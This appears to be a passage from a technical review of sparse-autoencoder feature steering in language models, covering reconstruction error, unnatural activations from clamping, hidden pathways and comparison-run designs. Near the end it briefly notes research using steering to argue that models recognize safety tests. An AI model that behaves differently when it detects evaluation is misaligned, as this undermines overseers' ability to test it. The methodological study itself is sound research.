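| Original | 61.1 | 51.8 | 56.6 |
| Reconstruction | 58.2 | 48.1 | 36.3 |
| Steered reconstruction | 62.7 | 49.4 | 39.5 |
| Steered, error kept | 64.5 | 52.7 | 58.1 |

Splicing in the unedited reconstruction lowered accuracy by 3 or 4 percentage points on the first two datasets and by 20 on Tiny ImageNet. Steering then raised accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by 3 points, leaving it 17 points below the original model. Comparing the steered reconstruction only with the original model would therefore make steering appear to lower accuracy by 17 points. With a version of CLIP that divides images into smaller patches, the splice alone lowered accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by only 6 points.

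Splicing also changes the predictions of language models, and at first the changes seemed far larger than the size of the error could explain. In 2024, the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee compared each SAE reconstruction in GPT-2 Small with a random point at the same distance from the original activation. The reconstructions changed the model's next-token probabilities much more than the random points did, and Gurnee called the errors pathological.

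Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced this result but found that much of it came from the choice of random directions. A model's activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, whereas a uniformly random direction treats them all alike. Lee and Heimersheim generated artificial activations with the same average and the same pattern of variation as real ones, and used the difference between two of them:

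random direction = x₁ − x₂

Moving the activation along these directions by the length of the error changed the predictions by about as much as the SAE's reconstruction did. Using the difference between two real activations as the direction gave similar results. The match was close at layer 6 but varied considerably between layers, and the experiment covered only GPT-2 Small. These results suggest that losing the error does roughly as much damage as a typical change of the same size, and that damage can still be large.

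The choice of random directions also matters when researchers use them as a control for steering. In Lee and Heimersheim's tests, every SAE's decoder directions affected the output more than uniformly random directions did. Some SAEs' features had larger effects than the better-matched directions, and others had smaller ones. A feature can therefore look special against a uniformly random control even when almost any realistic direction would have had as large an effect.

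### What the error contains

If an SAE misses a concept, that concept ends up in the reconstruction error. For example, if an activation is (a, b) and the SAE represents only the first coordinate, the error is (0, b), which is a linear function of the activation. Errors that depend on which features are active together would generally not be linear.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, split the error along these lines:

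e = Bx + n

The matrix B gives the best linear prediction of the error from the activation, and n is the part of the error that this prediction misses. B was fitted to 150,000 activations from Gemma 2 or Llama 3.1 models and tested on another 97,000. It predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE.

An SAE's reconstruction error can be a linear function of the activation without containing missing concepts. If an SAE made every activation x 10% too short, the error would be 0.1x, which is linear, even if the SAE had found every direction. Engels and colleagues checked for this and found that the predicted error pointed only partly along the activation (cosine similarity of about 0.5), so shrinkage was not the whole explanation.

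They then trained new SAEs on the two parts of one SAE's error. The new SAEs left 54% of the variance unexplained for the linear part and 59% for the nonlinear part. Features learned from the linear part also scored about 5 percentage points higher on an automated interpretability test. These differences suggest that the linear part contains more of the missing features, but they are too small to treat one part as concepts and the other as noise. Both parts affect the model's behavior, since adding either one back to the reconstruction restored performance roughly in proportion to that part's size.

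Larger SAEs probably won't remove the problem. In the middle layers, the nonlinear part of the error stayed about constant as the SAEs grew, provided the number of active features was fixed. A more powerful method of choosing feature activations reduced the total error by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. The abstract of the published version, *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, adds the hypothesis of an "introduced error", which would come from the SAE itself rather than from a concept it missed.

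Larger SAEs also tended to reconstruct the same tokens poorly as smaller ones did. An SAE with a low average error can therefore still have a large error on the prompt a researcher wants to test.

Suppose a concept contributes 10 along some direction, of which the feature captures 7 and the error holds 3. In an error-kept edit, ablating the feature leaves the 3. If 2 is enough for the later layers to produce the usual answer, the answer won't change, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the concept. Clamping the feature to 20 brings the total to 23, so the concept is stronger than the setting implies. If the output changes, though, the edit still shows that adding 13 along the direction affects it.

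### Removing errors from a circuit

Researchers can remove the reconstruction error to test whether it contains something the model needs. Marks, Rager and colleagues did this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), while studying how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. A circuit is a small part of the network that accounts for a behavior. They treated the model as a graph whose nodes are the SAE features and the reconstruction errors. To measure a node's importance, they estimated how the model's preference between two verb forms would change if the node took its value from a matching prompt, such as "The teachers" instead of "The teacher".

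They judged a circuit by how much of the model's performance survived when every node outside it was fixed at its average value:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) ÷ (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the model's average preference for the correct verb, and "nothing" means all the nodes are set to their averages. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model. Circuits with fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the performance, whereas circuits made of the model's own neurons needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half.

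The reconstruction errors accounted for only 1–15% of the variance in the activations, but removing them from the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how well a circuit of any size could perform. Removing errors from the outputs of the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately, and from the outputs of attention did less damage.

Marks and colleagues also ran the opposite test, in which they kept all the errors and removed just a few features. This eliminated the model's ability to choose the right verb. For this behavior, the model needed the residual errors but could not succeed with them alone, and ablating features while keeping the errors revealed important features.

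*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a preliminary study from the AI Safety Camp research program, examines the same behavior in Gemma-2-2B more closely. The model had to complete phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate" with the right form of a verb. When the researchers replaced the residual errors at the last token with their averages in all but the last two layers, faithfulness fell to 0.13. Then restoring about 25 features in layers 18 and 19 to their original values brought it back to between roughly 0.75 and 0.9.

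Much of the damage therefore seems to occur because later layers can't compute certain features without the earlier errors. The researchers suspect that the errors contain intermediate steps that the model spreads over several layers, so no single-layer SAE captures them. The errors could also contain ordinary features that the SAEs missed.

A reader suggested that removing the errors may instead make the activations so unusual that the later layers fail. One of the researchers replied that errors copied from a prompt with the other kind of subject made the other verb form more likely. If the errors only kept the activations realistic, it is hard to see why they would favor a particular verb form. This is good evidence that the errors carry information about the subject, although unusual activations may also contribute.

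The number of layers also matters. Averaging the errors in a few neighboring layers before layer 10 left faithfulness at 0.8 or higher, but averaging them throughout layers 11 to 18 reduced it to about 0.3. Most steering experiments edit one layer, so a splice there may do much less damage than these circuit experiments suggest.

The exact scores are fragile because faithfulness divides by the gap between the full model and the averaged model, which is close to zero on prompts where the model is unsure of the answer. Dropping these prompts lowered the average faithfulness of one circuit with about 1,000 nodes from 0.83 to 0.53.

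### Edits on a task with known variables

A stricter test of edits that keep the reconstruction error requires knowing what the right edit would do. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had identified the model components that solve this task and found that they use the two names and their order.

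The researchers first built a supervised dictionary, a set of directions calculated from sentences in which they already knew the names and their order. The direction for "Mary" as the recipient is the average activation on sentences where Mary is the recipient, minus the average over all sentences. To change the recipient from Mary to John, they subtracted Mary's direction, added John's, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The correct result was the model's answer after they copied in the activation from a sentence where the recipient was John.

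Before editing any features, they ran two tests of reconstruction:

- **Sufficiency:** replace the activations with their reconstructions and see how much of the model's preference for the correct name remains.
- **Necessity:** replace each activation with the average activation plus the reconstruction error. If the error contains nothing useful for the task, the model should do as badly as it does with the average alone.

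The necessity test directly checks for missing information. SAEs trained on sentences from the task did well on both tests, but SAEs trained on general web text did not. An SAE can therefore describe a model's activations reasonably well overall and still omit much of what the model uses for one task. SAEs used for steering are usually trained on broad collections of text, so they may have the same problem.

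SAEs that did well on these tests did not always produce good edits. The researchers tried to change a name or the order of the names by removing one SAE feature and adding another. With standard SAEs, these edits were much less accurate than the supervised ones, even though the reconstructions contained the necessary information. Newer types of SAE came close to the supervised edits, especially when the researchers picked the features that worked best for each sentence instead of choosing them by label. So an edit can fail because the information is in the reconstruction error, or because the SAE has mixed it with other information.

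Makelov and colleagues also tried using reconstructions in place of the real activations when choosing which features to change, and the results were worse.

### When the error changes the effect of an edit

Subtracting the result of an unedited splice from that of a spliced edit doesn't show how the feature would have behaved with the error present. Let F(x) be the output for an activation x, and let δ be the vector that the edit adds. The effect of the edit is then

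with the error: F(x + δ) − F(x)
without the error: F(x − e + δ) − F(x − e)

These are equal if the output changes linearly with the activation. Suppose instead that the output is the product of two coordinates, F(x) = x₁ × x₂, with x = (1, 3), e = (0, 2) and δ = (4, 0).

| Error | Output before the edit | Output after the edit | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 1 × 3 = 3 | 5 × 3 = 15 | 12 |
| Dropped | 1 × 1 = 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 4 |

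Comparing the spliced edit with the original model gives an effect of 5 − 3 = 2. Using the unedited splice as the baseline instead gives 5 − 1 = 4, but the effect in the original network is 12. Both estimates are too low because the splice removes the reconstruction error, which supplied most of the second coordinate, and that coordinate determines how strongly the output responds to the first.

Many steps in a transformer, including normalization, could produce such interactions. Engels and colleagues found that the reconstructions from one family of SAEs were about 10% shorter than the original activations. An edit of fixed size is therefore about 11% larger relative to the reconstruction than to the original activation, and normalization carries this difference into the next layer.

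The model may also respond differently to small changes around a reconstruction than around its own activations. When Lee and Heimersheim moved activations in the direction of the error, the predictions hardly changed at first and then changed faster. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that such plateaus, where small changes have little effect, surround the model's own activations but not synthetic ones assembled from SAE features. If reconstructions lack these plateaus too, a small edit could affect predictions when the reconstruction is spliced in, yet have almost no effect in the original model.

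In the CLIP experiments, steering raised accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by 1.5 points with the reconstruction error and apparently by 3.2 points without it. On CIFAR-100, the gains were 3.5 points with the error and 4.5 without it. Both differences are in the direction expected if the error made steering less effective, but they are only suggestive because the two edits may also have differed in strength.

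Ma and colleagues tested the joint effects of features while holding the error fixed. The effects did not add up exactly in any of 57 combinations of model, layer and behavior, though they did in control calculations where the rest of the network was linear. The departures from additivity were often small, and the researchers did not test interactions with the error. But the error is part of the same activation as the features, so there is no reason to expect its effects to add exactly to theirs.

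The effect measured with the reconstruction error included is the relevant one for claims about the original model. But clamping a feature while keeping the error fixed differs from a natural change in the feature. If the text changed so that the feature became more active, the error would usually change too. Clamping pairs the new feature value with the error from the old text, and this pairing may never occur on ordinary prompts.

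### Fixed errors in circuit tracing

Anthropic's circuit-tracing method takes the idea of a fixed error further. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the outputs of the model's MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones.

Replacing all the MLPs in an 18-layer model with these predictions produced a model that chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so it was harder than average text. The errors also accumulated, because each layer received the imperfect results of the layers before it.

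To study a particular prompt, the researchers added each layer's error back as a constant. They also froze the attention patterns and the amounts by which normalization divides the activations. The resulting model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. In its graph, error nodes have arrows to later features but none coming in, so the graph shows what an error influences but not what caused it.

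Holding the errors fixed makes the two models' outputs agree on one prompt, but the models may still respond differently to an edit. In the original model, changing an early feature also changes later activations, and with them the errors an SAE or transcoder would make there. In the frozen model, those errors stay the same. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve with a straight line, which works near the point where the line touches the curve.

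To test the approximation, matching edits were made in both models. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew substantially over further layers. The approximation did better at identifying which features influence each other most. Influence strength in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the earlier feature in the original model.

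The researchers check individual claims with constrained patching. They change a feature's contribution to the MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers and prevent the MLPs in that range from responding to the change. One feature writes to several layers, so if those MLPs responded, its effect could be counted twice, once through its own contribution to a later layer and again through that layer's response to its earlier contribution. MLPs after the range do respond, but the attention patterns stay fixed throughout.

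Constrained patching makes the edit more specific but excludes some of the feature's real effects. If a feature works by changing which words the model attends to, it will miss that change. It measures the feature's effect only along particular paths through the model, and the effect of an ordinary clamp may be larger or smaller.

A low reconstruction error can also make features seem to cover more of the model's computation than they do. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had an average error of about 11.5%, but on one example prompt, only 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt's words through features, and the other 39% began at error nodes.

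In many of these experiments, the researchers set features to the negative of their original values instead of zero, a choice they link to the variance the features leave unexplained. In the earlier example, where the feature captures 7 of the concept's 10 units, setting the feature to zero leaves 3, while reversing it gives 3 − 7 = −4. Reversal ensures that little of the concept survives, but it has the same risks as any negative clamp.

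### Confounder or gap in coverage

Reconstruction error is a confounder when a researcher compares the original model with a run that splices in the edited reconstruction. The feature and the error both changed, so either could explain a difference in the output. When both runs keep the error, it can't explain the difference, but it may contain part of the concept that the edit missed.

A gap in the features' coverage of a concept weakens negative results more than positive ones. The missing part may explain why ablating a feature leaves the answer unchanged, but it doesn't cast doubt on an effect when the answer does change. An interaction with the reconstruction error, by contrast, changes the size of a real effect.

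Most of the steering results in the earlier sections avoid the confounder because they keep the error.

| Treatment of the error | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Kept explicitly | Templeton and colleagues' clamps; O'Brien and colleagues' refusal experiments; the ablations by Guo and colleagues, Tiwari and colleagues, and Ma and colleagues |
| Kept because the edit only adds a vector | *SAIF*; *Steering grids*; *Pre-Intervention Prediction*; Khan and colleagues; Chalnev and colleagues |
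| Dropped in at least some runs | Kaneko and colleagues; Jin and colleagues' test of reconstructions; Chatzoudis and colleagues' reconstruction runs |
| Unclear | Sprejer and colleagues' edits with Auto Steer |

Anthropic's study of social bias also kept the error if the researchers followed *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

### Choosing the comparison runs

The error-kept edit should be the main test. Four further runs show how far to trust it:

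| Run | Activation | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | x | Baseline for the error-kept edit |
| Error-kept edit | x + δ | Effect of the edit in the original model |
| Unedited splice | x − e | Damage from losing the error |
| Spliced edit | x − e + δ | Effect without the error, after subtracting the unedited splice |
| Matched random edit | x + r, with r as long as δ | Effect of a realistic change of the same size |

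If the edit has different effects with and without the reconstruction error, the edit and the error interact. The random vector r should come from the difference between two ordinary activations, as in Lee and Heimersheim's experiment, and should be applied at the same layer and tokens as the edit. Researchers should test several random vectors, because some directions affect the output much more than others. A researcher who can only run edits with the reconstruction spliced in should at least compare them with the unedited splice, and should only draw conclusions about the network that runs on reconstructions.

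If ablating features doesn't change the model's output, researchers should also test the reconstruction error. They can keep the error and replace the rest of the activation with its average, as Makelov and colleagues did, or copy in the error from a prompt where the concept has a different value. If the copied error shifts the model's answer toward its answer to the other prompt, the model is using information that the SAE did not capture.

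Reporting results separately for tokens with large and small errors also helps. Chatzoudis and colleagues go further and turn steering off when the SAE reconstructs an image poorly. Their method scales all the active features at once, and the size of the error determines how far this differs from amplifying what is distinctive about the image. For a single-feature clamp, a large error instead means that the SAE has left much of that activation unexplained, so an unchanged output is weak evidence about whether the model uses the concept.

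## Clamping beyond the range the network produces

Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp a feature outside its recorded range to get interesting effects. They mostly tried values between −10 and 10 times the feature's recorded maximum. At 5 times the maximum, a transit infrastructure feature made Claude 3 Sonnet mention a bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have. The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration used 10 times the maximum. At around 100 times, the model typically broke down, for instance by repeating one token indefinitely.

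They suspect that such strong clamps are necessary because related features normally fire together, and a clamp moves only one of them. Suppose five related features each add 1 to a total on ordinary text about the bridge, and the model mentions the bridge when the total exceeds 4. If the other four features are inactive, clamping one to its ordinary value of 1 does not produce a mention, but clamping it to 5 does. The feature contributes to ordinary mentions of the bridge in this network, but it supplies only a fifth of the total.

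A different network could respond to the clamp in the same way. Its later layers might not respond to the feature's direction until the activation along it exceeds 4, which never happens on ordinary text. The feature would then not contribute to ordinary mentions, and the strong clamp alone couldn't distinguish the two networks. Raising all five features to their ordinary values would be a better test, because it should produce the mention only in the first network.

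Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) raised this worry before feature steering existed. In *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, they warned that editing an image classifier's activations directly could break the correlations between them. This might create activations that no input could produce and lead to misleading outputs. They hoped to avoid this by editing the latent code of an autoencoder, which they expected to capture those correlations. Clamping an SAE feature gives up much of that protection because it changes one feature without changing the features that usually accompany it.

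### Why edits leave the natural set

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that even edits using only natural values can produce unnatural activations. Suppose the activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r. One activation lies at the right edge, at (r, 0) from the center, and another at the top, at (0, r). Combining the first coordinate of the right-edge activation with the second coordinate of the top one gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the center, about 41% beyond the edge.

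By the general theorem, coordinate swaps always stay inside the natural set only if the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. The proof builds an arbitrary combination one coordinate at a time, starting from an activation with the desired first coordinate, then swapping in the desired second coordinate from another activation, and so on. If every swap stays inside the set, so does the finished combination. A convex set, one without holes or dents, meets this condition only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

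The same argument applies to feature activations. If two features never fire together on ordinary text, clamping one while the other is active creates a new combination, even if the clamped value is small. Staying below a feature's recorded maximum therefore doesn't guarantee a natural activation. But the theorem shows only that some swaps leave the set, not how many do, how far they go, or whether this affects the network's behavior.

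Grant and colleagues also measured how far edited activations were from natural ones in Llama models. They tested three methods: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and swapping values along learned directions. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other set. For all three methods, the edited activations were further from natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other.

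The SAE test, which clamped no features, shows that a spliced edit starts from an unusual activation, whereas a clamp that keeps the SAE's error term starts from the model's own activation. How far a clamp then moves the activation depends on its size, and Grant and colleagues cite published experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15.

### When a departure matters

An unnatural activation is harmless if the rest of the network treats it like a natural one. The simplest case is a change that the next layer's weights ignore. If W is the weight matrix, h the activation and v the unnatural part of the edit, then Wv = 0 implies

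W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

Grant and colleagues extend this to everything downstream, counting v as harmless if adding it to any activation in the relevant set leaves the output unchanged. For example, later layers might respond only to the sign of some quantity. An edit could then give that quantity a small positive value in a context where it is normally large and positive, without changing the output.

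Whether it is harmless to push activations outside the range the network produces depends on the claim being tested. A change that doesn't affect the model's answer may still alter the steps that lead to it, so it could mislead someone who studies those steps.

In their account, a departure is harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind but affects the output after the edit. A departure can also cause a dormant change, which shows up only in some contexts, so an edit might look clean on every prompt a researcher tries and still change the answer on others.

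### An answer that flips through a silent unit

Their main example is a network small enough to check by hand. It takes an activation (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) and calculates three units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)
u₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 0.5)
u₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The network answers A if the three units add up to more than zero, and B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. To turn B into A, the researcher adds the average A activation minus the average B activation:

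(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) − (0, 0, 1, 0.5) = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5)

| Input | Activation | u₁, u₂, u₃ | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 | A |
| A, second case | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, first case | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | B |
| B, second case | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first case, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
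| B, second case, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 | A |

The edit succeeds in both cases, but through different mechanisms. In the first case, the answer flips entirely because of u₃, which is zero on every natural input. u₃ becomes active because the edit pushes the fourth coordinate to −0.5, although its natural values are 0 and 1. If the edit stopped at zero, u₃ would stay inactive and the answer would remain B. In the second case, the answer flips because of u₁, which the network also uses for one kind of natural A. A researcher who saw only the answers would count two successes and couldn't tell that the first gives no evidence about how the network normally recognizes A.

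Grant and colleagues also test the edit by moving the edited activation to the nearest point between the two natural A activations. The flip then disappears, which they take as confirmation that the unnatural part of the edit caused it. This check is less convincing than it looks, because the nearest point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A activations, and the network scores it at zero. Since the network does not classify even the average A activation as A, the check would also reject the second flip, which used a natural unit. Looking at which units became active is more informative here.

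Grant and colleagues extend the example to show a dormant change by adding a context value and a third possible answer, C. After the edit to the first B case, the network switches to C once the context value exceeds 0.75. Without the edit, it switches only above 1.25. A test with the context value at 0.5 would not detect this change.

### Training edits to stay close

Grant and colleagues add a penalty for unnatural activations to distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS learns directions in a network's activations along which swapping values between inputs changes the output as a proposed algorithm predicts. For each swap, they average natural activations that already have the intended combination of values and penalize the edited activation for its distance from that average.

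In a language model with 7 billion parameters, small penalties brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without making the swaps less accurate. On artificial data with ten classes, a version of the penalty reduced the earth mover's distance along the relevant directions from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. Directions learned on one group of classes also transferred better to another group with the penalty than without it. Across 30 training runs, the distance explained 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes.

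The researchers acknowledge that the penalty doesn't distinguish harmful departures from harmless ones, and that smaller departures can still activate hidden pathways. The target is also an average, which can be unnatural, as (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) is in their example. The method adjusts which directions to edit, but an SAE's decoder directions are already fixed when someone clamps a feature. Only the size of the edit, or the set of features edited together, could change.

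### The dispute over dormant directions

The idea of a hidden pathway comes partly from an earlier dispute about swaps along learned directions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, begin with a network that copies its input x to its output through three units:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)
output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The third unit carries the input's effect to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second is dormant because it is always zero, though it would affect the output if it were active.

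Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and swaps in the value from an input of 5, along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping the third unit would produce the same output, but here the third unit hasn't changed. Because the disconnected unit differs between the two inputs, the swap changes the dormant unit, which then changes the output.

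They then looked for this in GPT-2 Small, using the task from the previous section, in which the model has to name the person who receives something. They used DAS to find a direction that seemed to carry the order of the names, first inside an MLP and then in the residual stream. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A figure above 100% means the preference reversed on average.

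| What the researchers swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without the part the MLP's output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without the part the relevant attention heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

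Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a component that cannot affect the output by itself, and swapping the whole MLP activation didn't help. The team also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They concluded that such directions exist almost automatically in MLPs, so finding one doesn't show that the MLP takes part in the task. The residual stream direction passed the same tests, so they recommend looking for directions there and checking more than the final output.

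Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reran the GPT-2 experiment and got similar numbers, but they reject the word "illusion". Their main argument is that the test would reject a correct explanation. They apply it to the third unit of the copying network, which both sides consider the right answer. When they remove the part of that unit's direction that the output weights map to zero, only 20% of its effect survives.

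The same arithmetic gives 40% for the misleading direction, so in this network it scores better than the correct one. Both scores depend on vector length. A swap along a direction normally uses a vector of length one, and rescaling the shortened vectors to that length restores the full effect for both. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the correct direction look worse, but in this example it makes it look better. With or without rescaling, the test can't separate the two directions here, which supports their broader point. The copying network is an extreme case, though, because it has a single output and so only one independent direction affects that output, compared with 768 in GPT-2's MLP.

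Wu and colleagues also consider flipping 4.2% of answers too weak an effect to count as a discovery, because GPT-2 gets about 92% of these sentences right. A large relative fall in preference can mean little, as when the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a consistent 50% reduction from one component is substantial, because three such components would change the answer. Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to a second experiment, which used a separate learned direction for each pair of facts, because a direction that fits one pair may only insert the second answer.

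The dispute is partly about what an explanation is for. Wu and colleagues regard the MLP direction as a real fact about the network's geometry, and they agree that such directions are common. Makelov and colleagues want to know what the network uses on ordinary inputs. Their experiments show that a swap can produce the predicted change by a route that ordinary inputs hardly use. The reply by Wu and colleagues shows that an effect shrinking under Makelov's test isn't enough to identify such a route. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). The conference version adds that the problem seems worst when a method overfits a small dataset.

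SAE features avoid part of this problem because SAE training doesn't reward directions for changing an answer, and because most steering takes place in the residual stream. A large clamp brings back the rest of the problem because it can set a dormant direction directly. A swap can move the dormant direction only with the help of a disconnected one, since the dormant direction has the same value on both inputs. Clamping the second unit of the copying network to 2 raises the output by 4, even though that unit has no effect on natural inputs.

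### How far an activation can move before outputs change

If small disturbances had little effect on a network's output, a feature might need a strong clamp even when nothing unusual was happening. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in an interim research report, looked for this insensitivity in GPT-2. Some theories of how networks pack many features into few dimensions predict that later layers correct small errors. If so, real activations should sit on plateaus like those in the previous section, and the output should be especially sensitive to changes toward a real feature.

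They tested this by changing activations at an early layer and measuring how much later activations moved. When they gradually moved one real activation toward another, the output didn't change in proportion. *Activation plateaus* (2025), a follow-up by another researcher, reports that the output typically changes very little for most of the way but shifts suddenly somewhere in the middle. *Characterizing stable regions* (2024) reports that the regions where the output barely changes appear much larger than those where the network's calculations are exactly linear.

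*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* confirms that direction matters as well as distance, since the model is more sensitive to changes toward real activations than to changes in random directions. Activations assembled from SAE features came closer to real ones when they imitated how features normally occur together. Even these lacked plateaus, so a list of active features probably leaves out something that the later layers respond to.

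Lee and Heimersheim found that whether SAE directions look special depends on the SAE as well as on the random directions they are compared with. Features from SAEs that allow fewer active features per token affected the output more. Features from SAEs trained to preserve the model's output, and not just its activations, were no more influential than those from ordinary SAEs. A feature's effect per unit of activation therefore depends partly on how the SAE was trained.

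Plateaus give a second explanation for Templeton and colleagues' observation. A clamp may do nothing at ordinary values because the prompt's activation is in the middle of a flat region, and a stronger clamp pushes it over the edge. The activation could then land in the region for text about bridges, or in a region that no text reaches. Much of this work used GPT-2, a small and old model, and most of it didn't involve clamping, so how well the results apply to clamps on a model like Claude 3 Sonnet is unclear.

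Coherent output doesn't show that a clamped value is within the range the network produces. Durmus and colleagues found that accuracy held up at steering factors between −5 and 5. If those factors are multiples of each feature's maximum, as in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, most of that range is outside the values the features take on ordinary text.

### Designs that stay in range

Ablation is the easiest way to keep a feature within its natural range. Pochinkov (2024) proposes "peak ablation" for neurons, which sets each one to its most common value, and compares how much different kinds of ablation harm a model. An SAE feature's most common value is zero, so ordinary ablation to zero already does this. Ablating to the average is less natural, because a feature that fires on 1% of tokens with an activation of 5 averages 0.05, a value it may almost never take. Zero can also be unusual in context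 if the features that normally accompany this one are still active.

Copying in a feature's value from another prompt guarantees that the value is real, but not the combination. Grant and colleagues give an example in which the first two coordinates are always equal and cancel out:

output = x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ + 0.5x₄

For (1, 1, 1, 1) the output is 1. Copying the second coordinate from (3, 3, −1, −1) gives (1, 3, 1, 1), with an output of −1. The sign flips, although on natural inputs it depends only on the last two coordinates. Such exact cancellation is considered unlikely in practice. Copying the first two coordinates together would avoid the error, and researchers can similarly copy a whole group of features that tend to fire together. The result is then less specific, because the effect can be attributed only to the group.

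Small steps around a feature's natural value keep both the value and its combination with other features close to normal. They are also less likely to switch on units that would otherwise be silent. But their effect may be too small to detect. Suppose a model mentions a bridge in 0.1% of its responses, and raising a feature slightly increases the log-odds of a mention by 0.1. The rate rises to about 0.11%. Detecting that difference 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level would take about 1.5 million responses with the edit and as many without it. Detecting an edit with ten times the effect on the log-odds would take about 10,000 of each.

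Reading the model's probabilities directly avoids sampling noise, so a single prompt can reveal a change of 0.1 in the log-odds. But almost any edit changes the probabilities a little, even one in a random direction, so the experimenter has to show that the feature's effect is larger or more specific than that of a realistic random edit of the same size. It may not be if the activation is on a plateau, where small steps barely change the output. A null result from a small step therefore shows only that the output is insensitive near this activation. The feature could still matter a great deal when it moves through its full natural range.

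To plot a dose-response curve, the researcher tries many edit strengths, from zero to beyond the feature's recorded maximum, and measures the effect of each. In the four-dimensional example, both B edits flip the answer at full strength, but their curves are quite different. Let k be the fraction of the edit applied. In the first B case, the total stays at zero until k reaches two-thirds, when the silent unit switches on. In the second, the total is 0.25k up to the full edit, so it rises from the start, through a unit the network normally uses.

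A flat stretch followed by a jump can come from an ordinary threshold in the network rather than a hidden pathway. In the earlier example of five related features, the curve for one feature is flat until its activation exceeds 4, yet the feature does contribute on ordinary text. Measuring the curve again with the other four features at their ordinary values would move the jump down to an activation just above zero, well inside the natural range. If the jump stayed where it was, the strong clamp would be causing behavior that the network doesn't produce on its own.

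## What steering has been taken to show about model cognition

Researchers have used steering to argue that a model understands bugs in code, takes on a malicious character, recognizes safety tests, and role-plays when it denies being conscious. Some of these claims have much stronger evidence than others.

### An invented error message

Clamping the code error feature up made Claude 3 Sonnet invent an error message, and clamping it down made the model predict output as if a real bug weren't there. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature down and also ended the faulty code with ">>>", the marker for a new line of Python, the model rewrote the code without the bug. They took this as a sign of a "deep connection" between the feature and the model's understanding of bugs, but called the rewriting "somewhat delicate" because it depended on the details of the prompt.

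Each result is a single example, with no success rate and no comparison with other features clamped equally hard.

A simpler explanation is that the feature only makes error messages more or less likely. Clamping it down would then rule out an error message, and the next most likely text would be the output the programmer obviously intended. That accounts for the first two results without any change in how the model reads the code. It doesn't easily account for the rewriting, but that result is the least reliable of the three.

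The evidence is better for another of their features, which fires on the names of functions that add numbers, including functions that add only by calling another function. When the model had to run code containing such a function, this feature was among the ten with the highest attribution. Clamping it on code that didn't add anything made the model behave as if it had been asked to add. The attribution result comes from an ordinary prompt, so it supports a claim about the unedited model that clamping alone couldn't.

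### A toxic persona

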